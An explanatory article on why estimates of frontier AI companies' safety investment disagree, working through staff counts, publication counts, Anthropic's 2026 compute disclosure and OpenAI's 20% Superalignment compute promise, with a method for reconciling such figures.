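# Reconciling conflicting estimates of AI companies' safety investment

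## What safety investment means and why estimates of it disagree

Safety investment is the staff, computing power and money that an AI company devotes to work whose main purpose is making AI systems safe. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and researching why models sometimes deceive their users. Most of the public argument concerns frontier AI companies, the few firms (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable models. Critics, policy researchers and some of the companies want to know how much of these firms' effort goes to safety, but the published estimates differ several-fold.

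Company accounts seldom settle these disagreements because they rarely list safety as a separate cost. Accountants sort costs by what the company bought or by broad function, so a safety researcher's salary is counted with other salaries, and the chips that run a safety experiment are counted with other chips. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) lists that expense for the first half of the year and a much larger charge for revaluing financial instruments, but no amount for safety.

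### Four kinds of evidence

Outsiders therefore work from indirect evidence. A disclosure is a figure that a company publishes about itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The 6% compute share reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) comes from the last of these measures. Disclosures are valuable because only the company can see its own logs, but the company also picks the definition and the period. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor these metrics from inside the company, which would help with that weakness.

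Counts of staff or papers start from public information, such as job titles, vacancies and publications. *Leading AI companies*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, provides data for such counts, including a database of staff, revenue and compute and a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counted staff and called the result "a rough estimate". Olson found it disturbing that investment in safety roles was tiny compared with the money going into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, using an AI model to sort their titles into safety, capabilities and other.

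A budget reconstruction is an outsider's estimate of spending, built from financial filings, press reports, staff numbers and prices. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* illustrates the method. For each company, the researchers assign a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, sample from those ranges, and report a median with a 90% credible interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. Filings can narrow the ranges. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, Epoch AI took research compute spending directly from their listing documents. These methods produce totals, so an estimator who wants a safety figure must still guess what share went to safety, and that guess accounts for much of the uncertainty.

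Testimony is what current or former insiders say, whether on the record, anonymously or under oath. It can reveal what filings and job titles would not, such as whether a team with "safety" in its name mostly works on something else. But it tends not to include numbers. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) quotes insiders who told the news site Axios that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. That is a judgment about priorities, which can't be converted into a percentage.

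### Every estimate is a ratio

Whatever the evidence, an estimate of safety's share has the same form:

safety share = work counted as safety ÷ base

The base is the total against which safety's share is measured: all employees, research staff, research compute (computing power for developing models rather than serving customers) or total spending. If a hypothetical company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers, and 100 of those researchers work on safety, then safety staff are 2% of employees and 10% of researchers. A critic could publish the first figure and the company the second, and both would have counted correctly.

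The top of the ratio can change just as easily. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a company's compute disclosure. Serving customers takes 19% of compute, research on capabilities (making models more powerful) takes 64%, and research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4%. Another 4% goes to safeguard classifiers, which are models that run alongside the product and check for misuse by customers. Some chips sit idle. If we assume that all of the non-capabilities research is safety research, this one allocation supports four different estimates of the share that goes to safety.

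| Work counted as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities research only | 4% | 6% |
| The same plus safeguard classifiers | 8% | 11% |

(The last figure includes the classifiers in both the safety count and the base.) The largest figure is nearly three times the smallest, though all of them describe the same use of chips.

### Five causes of disagreement

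Estimates of safety investment disagree most because they define it differently, and much of the difficulty is in classifying work that serves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition of capabilities. They do so deliberately, because they are drafting a rule for companies that would have a motive to relabel capabilities work, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else. That is sensible for a rule, but it undercounts safety effort, because a project can have safety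 as its main purpose and still improve the model. The work their rule leaves outside capabilities is not all safety work either, since it can include narrow product development.

Estimates that use different bases are easier to reconcile, provided that the estimator knows both totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and half inference, which means running finished models for users. If a company with that split uses 6% of its research compute for safety, that is 3% of its total compute. The same conversion does not apply every year, since OpenAI used a higher share of its compute for research in 2024.

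Estimates also differ in whether they measure people, compute, money or papers. Suppose the invented company's 100 safety researchers each use half as much compute as each of the other 900. Safety is then 10% of research staff but about 5% of the compute that researchers use. Paper counts are even harder to compare, because companies publish in different ways. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* includes a warning to discount its comparison of Google DeepMind with the other two companies, because listing a paper in an index is not the same as putting a post on the company's front page.

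The date of an estimate matters more for AI companies than in most industries because their spending grows so quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace, the total grows by more than half in four months, roughly the time between Olson's staff count in March and the July week used for Anthropic's compute estimate. If safety spending stayed flat for a year while the total quadrupled, a 6% share would fall to 1.5%. Even estimators who are careful about dates have to accept some mismatch. The latest accounts that Epoch AI could use for MiniMax ran from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, while those for Z.ai ran from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

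The fifth cause is error in counting, reading or arithmetic. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a web page with little authority, compares worldwide safety spending of $700 million to $1.25 billion a year with capabilities investment of more than $100 billion, and gives the ratio as roughly 100:1 to 150:1. At $100 billion the ratio runs from 80:1 to 143:1, and no single capabilities total produces both ends of the stated range. Loose rounding may explain the mismatch. A method that looks tidy can also contain errors. The count of publications rounds each title's estimated probability of being about safety to yes or no, so a title at 55% counts in full and one at 45% is not counted. If the model that reads the titles is slightly biased in one direction, rounding can increase the bias.

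### Why most gaps are not contradictions

Two figures contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. In the invented company, "2% of employees" and "10% of researchers" are both true because there are five employees for every researcher. Estimates that differ in definition, unit or date may also both be accurate, since they measure different things. A gap is evidence of a mistake only if it remains once both figures share a definition, base, unit and date.

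Estimates can also agree by accident, so a staff share of 4% and a compute share of 4% don't necessarily confirm each other.

Explaining disagreements by differences in definition risks excusing poor estimates. Converting an estimate to a different base takes one multiplication, but converting it to a different definition requires knowing how much mixed-purpose work there is, which outsiders mostly don't. Anyone with a poor estimate can therefore claim to have meant something different by "safety." A figure published without its definition deserves less weight because it cannot be shown to be wrong.

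### Who uses the figures

Until recently, these numbers were used mainly in public argument. In the autumn of 2026 they became part of proposals for "pacing," which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. Anthropic says it tracks compute because compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research and could be used for pacing, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use their compute and third-party auditors to check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and that there is no hidden compute elsewhere.

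A cap could then be based on those reports. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI, by about a year. Under such a cap, whether a company is in breach depends on how its mixed-purpose work is counted. IFP, a think tank, proposes a policy that would take effect only once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. It would then reward companies for moving resources out of the risky activities and into either safety and resilience or wider use of existing AI.

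Economists need the figures as a starting point. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, and the answer depends in part on how the company initially divides its compute. In one run of the model, taking the extra compute from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, though the size of that effect comes from Gan's assumptions. A regulator applying the model to a real company would still need to know its current allocation.

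Investors have their own reason to want estimates of safety investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anyone who buys shares might want to know how much that balancing costs.

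### The worked question and the method

The worked example from here on is estimating the share of Anthropic's research and development spending in mid-2026 that went to work whose main purpose was safety. This specifies the definition (main purpose), the base (research and development spending), the unit (money) and the date.

A chart by R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, so each percentage point of it is about $97 million. The $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure is a different total that overlaps with this one. EconoTimes also reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which together imply operating costs of about $17 billion. The two totals add up to $18.7 billion, so if both belong to those operating costs, at least $1.7 billion is counted in both, presumably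 as compute used for research.

None of the available evidence answers the question as worded. Anthropic's own estimate concerns compute in a single July week, and the staff count concerns people in March. Getting from such figures to a defensible range takes six steps, in this order:

1. Record how each figure came about: who made it, from what evidence, and with what definition, base, unit and date.
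2. Convert the figures to one definition and one unit, and write down every assumption that the conversion needs.
3. Remove copies and double counting. Dependent sources, which share an origin or an error, add little evidence by agreeing, and a copy that someone has converted to another base can look like a new finding.
4. Set bounds, the values that the true share cannot be below or above if the stated assumptions hold.
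5. Combine the estimates that can be combined, giving most weight to agreement between methods whose errors have different causes. This is triangulation.
6. Report the range together with the uncertainty that remains.

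## Recording outside counts of staff and papers

An outside count of safety staff or safety papers depends on the list the author worked from and the rule for deciding what on that list counts as safety. Before comparing such a count with anything else, an analyst should write down six things:

- what the author counted, such as people, vacancies, papers or full-time equivalents (one full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, so two half-time people count as one)
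- the inclusion rule, meaning the test for whether a person or paper counts as safety
- the lists that the author worked from, such as team pages, LinkedIn or a company's publications index
- the date of the data, which can be earlier than the date of publication
- the base, if the author gives a share
- the direction in which the count probably errs

The last entry depends on what the analyst wants to know. A count of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, may be exactly right and still far too low as an estimate of all safety staff. The worked question is about work whose main purpose is safety, so the analyst should record whether the count is probably too high or too low for that definition. If the author doesn't give a rule or a list, the entry should stay blank, because later readers may mistake a plausible guess for something the author wrote.

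### Safety roles at four companies

Olson's Bloomberg column of March 18, 2026 covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The figures are behind Bloomberg's paywall, so an analyst who takes them from a summary should note which one. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or at most about 3.4%.

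The entries for the rule and the lists stay almost empty. Olson writes of "safety-oriented roles", but Mentat says the counting method is undisclosed and that several kinds of job could qualify: alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety (dealing with misuse and harm to users) and policy. A count that includes all four could be several times larger than a count of alignment researchers alone.

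Mentat gives about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. It presents these as reported figures, and it isn't clear whether Olson used them. Mentat gives no separate number for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If the 373 includes the OpenAI and xAI figures, about 170 people remain for the other two companies combined. An analyst can use that remainder, but should note that it was calculated by subtraction and rests on an unconfirmed assumption.

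The base needs as much care as the count, because it includes everyone the companies employ. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) covers vacancies in the same month as Olson's column. Sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If hiring follows these vacancies, safety's share of all employees will tend to fall even at a company that keeps dividing its researchers between safety and capabilities in the same proportions.

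The share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety can't be calculated by dividing 3.4% by 12% (which gives 28%), because the 3.4% is an average over four companies and the 12% describes vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson explain that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that a single listing might lead to one hire, ten or none.

The "all employees" base also differs between companies. Google's existing sales organization sells Gemini, so Google DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. xAI had 27 openings for human data roles, whereas other companies tend to outsource the labeling of training data. A company can therefore raise its safety share by outsourcing its labeling.

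Total headcount also changes quickly. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), whose title extends Olson's claim about four companies to the whole field, reports that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI's safety staff stayed at 200, their share of employees would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%.

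The record needs separate entries for the direction of error in the number of people and in the percentage. The number of people could be too high if Olson accepted job titles generously, or too low because a count of full-time staff leaves out everyone who works on safety part of the time. The percentage is probably too low as an estimate of safety's share of research staff.

### Full-time technical researchers

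Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) measures the growth of AI safety as a field, including universities and nonprofits, and counts company staff as part of that wider field. He estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents do technical safety research and another 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical total includes 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, with no entry for xAI. The non-technical table includes 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and has no entry for Anthropic.

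When a reader asked in the comments how he made these estimates, McAleese explained that he had looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn, and the organization's research and who was associated with it. He then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". All his company figures are multiples of five, so an analyst shouldn't read much into a difference of five or ten people.

Another commenter was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small and asked what the criteria were. McAleese replied that he had partly inferred the numbers from research agendas and output, and that he included teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. As far as he knew, each company had only a few such teams, but he said he might be underestimating because both companies were growing rapidly. He also acknowledged a weakness in this approach, which was that many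 other staff might work on safety some of the time and together could add significantly to the effective number.

I think that last point matters most for anyone reusing the figures.

A count of full-time equivalents would include part-time work, so ten people who each spend a fifth of their time on safety would count as two. McAleese's rule leaves them out, so his figures measure the size of dedicated research teams. Counting by team can also mislead when companies reorganize. Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its members elsewhere in the company. A count by team would then fall by seven, even if they kept doing similar work.

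Other commenters tried to estimate the undercount. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, a third higher than McAleese's figure. Another noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the 2022 and 2025 versions. For 2016, the estimate went from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who were already in the field, the true number today could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

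That correction is weaker than it looks, because part of the upward revision doesn't come from counting people who were missed before. McAleese answered that the new version covers more organizations and also makes a different assumption about growth. In 2022 he assumed that each organization began with one person and grew steadily, but in 2025 he gave each organization its current size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind is therefore listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. The new assumption inflates the counts for early years but doesn't change the 2025 figure. Even doubling the Anthropic figure would only bring it to 80.

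OpenAI's 15 is the most surprising number, but it is less surprising under such a narrow rule. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left. He was describing a specialized group much smaller than OpenAI's whole safety staff.

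McAleese gives no base, so a share has to borrow one. Intelligibberish puts Anthropic at about 1,500 employees in March 2026, which would make 40 researchers 2.7% of the company. But the 40 dates from 2025, when Anthropic was presumably smaller, so the share at that time was probably higher. (A reader also found one organization listed twice, but it was not one of these companies.)

### Titles of publications

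Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, posted on fi-le.net on January 8, 2026, counts publications. Finke collected the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while Google DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model classified each title as safety or not, and Finke then fitted a curve for each company to estimate the chance that a publication from a given time was about safety.

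The results went against the companies' reputations. Anthropic's safety share fell over time, OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that people who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

The samples are small for this purpose. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts were about safety, the 90% margin of error on that share would be about 20 percentage points. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, it would be about 34 points. Finke's curves are more precise because they pool neighboring years, but the 90% confidence intervals for the three companies still overlap or nearly overlap.

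In a cross-post of the analysis, Finke says it accurately measures something whose connection to what people want to know is doubtful. Finke considers its most serious fault to be that it counts every publication equally, however much work each represents. Finke suggests using preprints (papers released before peer review) and weighting them by the number of authors, which would bring the count closer to research effort.

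Commenters on the cross-post raised two problems that are harder to fix. The first is that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the capability ones. Safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. Finke replied that one might expect successful capability research to appear after about six months, but the commenter maintained that frontier companies seldom release it. If the commenter is right, filtering public papers would not recover the true share.

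The second problem is that Finke's program did not search Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts much of its safety research. If, say, 43 of the 86 posts were about safety and the alignment blog held 30 more, including them would raise Anthropic's safety share from 50% to 63%. If Anthropic put more of its safety research on that blog over the years, the safety share on its main research page would fall even if its research had not changed. Finke also suggests that the share may have fallen because the teams behind products such as the coding tool Claude Code had more to announce. The decline is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic reduced its safety work.

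Google DeepMind's share is distorted in a different way, because the company also publishes a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. Those papers increase the total, so safety makes up a smaller share than it would of language-model research alone.

### The records side by side

With the blanks left in, the three records look like this:

| Entry | Olson | McAleese | Finke |
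|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | People in full-time safety roles | Members of full-time research teams | Blog posts and papers |
| Inclusion rule | "Safety-oriented roles" | Technical safety or interpretability | Title more likely than not about safety |
| Lists | Blank | Team pages, LinkedIn, research output | Two company blogs, one paper index |
| Date | March 2026 | 2025 | Up to 2025, from different starting years |
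| Base | All employees | None | All publications on the same lists |
| Probable error | Unclear for people, low as a share of research staff | Low | High if capability work is unpublished, low if safety posts are missing |

The company figures are harder to line up, because only McAleese gives a number for each of the three largest companies:

| Company | Reported safety staff, 2026 | Technical researchers, 2025 | Governance staff, 2025 | Safety share of publications |
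|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 170 with Google DeepMind, by subtraction | 40 | Not listed | Falling |
| Google DeepMind | See Anthropic | 30 | 10 | Rising slightly |
| OpenAI | About 200 | 15 | 10 | Rising |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | Not listed | Not listed | Not covered |

Excluding xAI, Olson's total is about 370 people, while McAleese counts 85 technical researchers at the same three companies. Adding McAleese's governance staff, whom a broad reading of "safety-oriented roles" would include, brings his total to 105. The companies also grew between the two counts. McAleese measured growth of 21% a year for technical safety as a whole, but that rate is probably too low because his method inflates the early years. Even on the generous assumption that the research teams at all three companies doubled, his total would be 190, about 180 short of Olson's.

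Nearly all of that shortfall is at OpenAI. On the same generous assumptions, McAleese's figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to 150 people, compared with the 170 left in Olson's total after subtracting 200 for OpenAI. Both numbers are so rough that they don't really conflict. For OpenAI, McAleese's figure is 40, compared with 200. The other 160 people would have to work in safety roles outside the research and governance teams, such as trust and safety. That is plausible for a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, but nobody outside can check it without a published list. The analyst should record the OpenAI gap as possibly due to the inclusion rule and otherwise unexplained. If Olson's count never included the figure of 200, the remainder of 170 is also wrong, and the apparent agreement on the other two companies no longer holds.

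### Whether the counts rank the companies alike

The counts disagree even on which company does the most. By number of people, McAleese ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI last of the three, while Mentat's figures put OpenAI first, since its 200 exceeds the 170 that the other two share.

Ranking companies by the share of employees who work on safety requires each company's total headcount. With Intelligibberish's workforce figures, the researchers McAleese counted are 2.7% of Anthropic and 0.3% of OpenAI. Google DeepMind falls between them if it has about 1,100 to 9,000 employees. On Mentat's figures, safety staff are 4.4% of OpenAI, and Anthropic would need at least 67 to match that. It could easily have that many out of the 170, so either company might rank first.

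Finke reads the publication data as showing that Anthropic and OpenAI are now about level. This third estimate is hard to reconcile with McAleese's figures, in which Anthropic's share of staff is eight times OpenAI's. Google DeepMind can't be ranked reliably in the publication data because its index isn't comparable with the two blogs.

This disagreement is weak evidence against any one of the counts, because the intervals in Finke's data overlap and McAleese's data involves guesswork. Agreement would also have been weak evidence in their favor, since three companies can be ranked in only six ways and two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

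## Recording company disclosures and insiders' accounts

Outsiders can check a count of a company's blog posts, but not how many hours its chips ran. An analyst who uses a figure from the company or an insider therefore relies on someone else's access to the evidence. The record of such a figure needs the same entries as the record of a staff count, as well as who could see the underlying data and what they stood to gain from the number.

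### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published its compute figures for July 13 to 20. According to Wheatley, this was only days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Safety research used about 6% of the compute that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute that went to AI-driven AI research, meaning research that AI systems themselves carry out, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

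The 12% has a smaller base than the 6%, so adding them would be a mistake. (EconoTimes describes the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all research compute, which is a different quantity.) Taken together, though, the two figures reveal something about AI-driven research. Let research compute be 100 units, of which safety uses 6, and let AI-driven research use x units. Safety's part of the AI-driven research is 0.12x, which can't exceed the 6 units that safety uses in total:

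0.12x ≤ 6, so x ≤ 50

AI-driven research therefore used at most half of Anthropic's research compute that week, or at most about 57% if both percentages had the largest possible rounding error. Whatever the exact figure, AI systems drove twice as large a share of safety research as of research overall, measured by compute.

Another figure in the disclosure suggests a rough value for x. IT之家 reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Anthropic estimated this from a sample of about 15,000 tasks, so it measures work rather than compute. If x were 26, safety would use about 3.1 of the 26 AI-driven units and 2.9 of the other 74 (about 4%). Safety's share may be lower in the human-led part because people still direct the largest training runs, which would add a lot of capability compute there.

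### What "conservative" covers

Anthropic calls its percentages conservative because it did not count safety work that also advances capability, and left out the compute that runs its safeguard classifiers.

The worked question asks about work whose main purpose is safety, so the treatment of mixed-purpose work matters more than the classifiers do. If Anthropic left out all mixed-purpose work, it left out some whose main purpose was safety, and 6% is too low. Most of the classifiers' compute is part of the cost of serving customers, which falls outside research and development spending, but research to build better classifiers falls within it.

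Anthropic's description of its estimate as "conservative" accounts only for the errors it mentioned. The company also decided which projects were purely about safety, and generous decisions would raise the 6% figure. Staff may sincerely regard a project as safety research even if its results later help to train a more capable model. But 6% is modest for a company with Anthropic's reputation, and a company trying to flatter itself could probably have found a definition that gave a larger figure. The analyst should record the estimate as "probably low, because of mixed-purpose work", since later readers will find the reason more useful than the word "conservative".

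### One week, and only compute

Anthropic describes the figures as a snapshot. A single week can't show a trend, and it may not be typical, because safety's share depends on how much compute the company uses for other work. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week. If all research uses 100 units in a week, safety's share is 6%. If a large training run then raises the total to 150, the share falls to 4%, and if the run ends and the total drops to 60, the share rises to 10%.

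Conditions inside the company were also changing fast. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. An analyst who uses the July figure for "mid-2026" assumes that the week was typical and should state that assumption.

Compute is also a poor measure of effort. IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. Two people could spend a month reading a model's answers to find out when it lies, and use less compute than a colleague's overnight training experiment. The 6% figure therefore probably underestimates safety's share of researchers' time. Safety's share of research and development spending lies between its shares of compute and time, because that spending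 pays for both chips and salaries.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI's best-known figure for safety compute was a promise it made in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort.

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced they were leaving. Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had never kept its promise. About half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team's compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every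 quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, managers routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of these refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

A more precise figure came in 2026, in a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, summarizes the article's finding about the promise by saying that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The newsletter doesn't state what the 1–2% is a percentage of, so the analyst should leave the base blank in the record until someone fills it in from the original article.

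The age of the hardware matters too. If the 1–2% is a share of chips, and the team's chips were half as fast as OpenAI's average chip, the team had 0.5–1% of the company's compute. If the New Yorker's sources had already allowed for speed, this correction would count the difference twice.

OpenAI's public replies haven't settled the figure. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman answered Leike's public criticism by thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They favored testing the models under development over theoretical research on future ones. In 2026 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." None of the replies that Tech Brew quotes addresses the 1–2% figure. The analyst should record that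 OpenAI gave no figure of its own, but shouldn't treat that as agreement.

### What the promise required

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. Whether OpenAI broke its promise while the team existed depends on which calculation is used.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, so 20% is 20 units. If a unit is an amount of computing that can be used only once, the team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If a unit is a group of chips that keeps running, the team would have 20 units every year. The wording of the promise fits both interpretations. Kahn's source also mentioned a third possibility, in which the team would get 1% or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

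Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, described the promise more generously, as 20% of the company's compute, omitting the words "secured to date". On that reading, the amount promised would grow with the company, whereas on the others it is fixed and its share of OpenAI's compute shrinks as the company expands. For example, a constant 5 units a year is 5% of a year's compute when OpenAI uses 100 units, and 1.25% when it uses 400.

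| Reading of the promise | Units due per year | Share if the company uses 100 units | Share if it uses 400 units | Does 1–2% of that year's compute fall short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5% | 1.25% | Yes at 100, not clearly at 400 |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20% | 5% | Yes |
| 1 or 2 units for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2, then 17 or 14 | 1–2%, then 14–17% | 0.25–0.5%, then 3.5–4.25% | Only in the fourth year |
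| A fifth of all compute, however much there is | 20, rising to 80 | 20% | 20% | Yes |

A shortfall is hardest to establish if the promised compute was to be spread evenly. If OpenAI used 400 units a year, 1–2% would be 4 to 8 units, a range that includes the 5 units due. But the team lasted only about ten months. For 5 units to be 2% of OpenAI's compute, the company would have had to use 250 units a year in that period, and for 5 units to be 1%, it would have had to use 500. Those amounts are two and a half to five times the compute it had secured by July 2023, which seems unlikely so soon. If the New Yorker's 1–2% instead refers to the compute secured by July 2023, it equals 1 to 2 units, and the shortfall doesn't depend on growth.

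The reported 1–2% therefore contradicts the readings that require 20 units or more every year, and probably the even spread as well. It fits the reading in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. Under that reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little at first and still claimed to be on schedule, although it then disbanded the team three years before the deadline.

Kahn's main finding is weaker evidence than it appears. If OpenAI had spread the compute evenly, the team would have received only about 4 units in its first ten months, which is also far from 20. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they suggest that the team wanted compute it could have used and that its managers chose to allocate it elsewhere.

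OpenAI promised the compute to an effort rather than to a particular team, and the four years end in July 2027. In principle, it could still deliver the compute to other safety researchers, and accounts of the team that closed in 2024 can't rule that out. However, Tech Brew reports that the company has closed most of its safety teams.

### What to record about testimony

For testimony, an analyst should record what the speaker could see, when they spoke and about what period, what they stood to gain or lose, exactly what they claimed, and whether they learned it independently of other witnesses. For OpenAI's promise, the entries look like this:

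| Entry | Kahn's anonymous sources | Jan Leike | The New Yorker's 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Familiar with the team's work, positions unknown | Co-led the team | Blank |
| Date | May 2024, about the previous ten months | May 2024, about "the past few months" | 2026, about 2023–24 |
| Interest | Feared losing jobs or equity | Had just resigned and was criticizing OpenAI | Blank |
| Exact claim | Never close to 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | "Sometimes we were struggling for compute" | About 1–2%, base blank, on the oldest hardware |
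| Independence | May have learned it from the same managers | Posted before Kahn's article appeared | May include some of Kahn's sources |

An insider may know one part of a ratio without knowing the other. A researcher on the team would know that managers had refused a request for chips but might not know how many chips OpenAI had altogether. That researcher's account is therefore better evidence that the team was short of compute than it is for a specific percentage.

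Insiders can also lose access before the events in question. The New Yorker article draws on more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took at OpenAI, but he left years before the promise, so his notes can't support the 1–2% figure. He also now runs a competitor. Sutskever was still at OpenAI when it made the promise, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after November 2023, when he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman.

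An insider's personal stake can make their testimony more or less credible. OpenAI required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. People who spoke despite that risk probably believed what they said. But any who had been refused chips may have remembered the refusals better than the approvals.

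The exact claim is best quoted directly wherever possible. Leike gave no percentage, so an analyst who cites him for the 1–2% figure is attributing more to him than he said. His posts support only the weaker claim that the team sometimes lacked compute.

The sources' independence is the hardest entry to fill in. Six people who knew a team of about 25 may all have heard the same explanation from McGrew, and if he was wrong about the total, all six would be wrong too. However, five said that access to compute worsened after the attempt to remove Altman, while the sixth said the problems had existed from the beginning. Sources who had agreed on a story beforehand would probably not have contradicted each other so openly, so the disagreement slightly strengthens their shared claim that the team was short of compute. It leaves open whether the shortage got worse.

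Sworn testimony needs the same entries. It deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because witnesses can be punished for perjury, but a witness under oath may still lack access to the company's totals. Lawyers also choose the questions, and a lawyer trying to show that an executive was dishonest may never ask how much compute a team received or how the company calculated that amount.

### What an audit would add

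Company logs could be used to answer many of the questions that the witnesses can't. Lifland wants companies to publish verified compute allocation disclosures, which are audited compute reports based on these logs. In a November 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce one.

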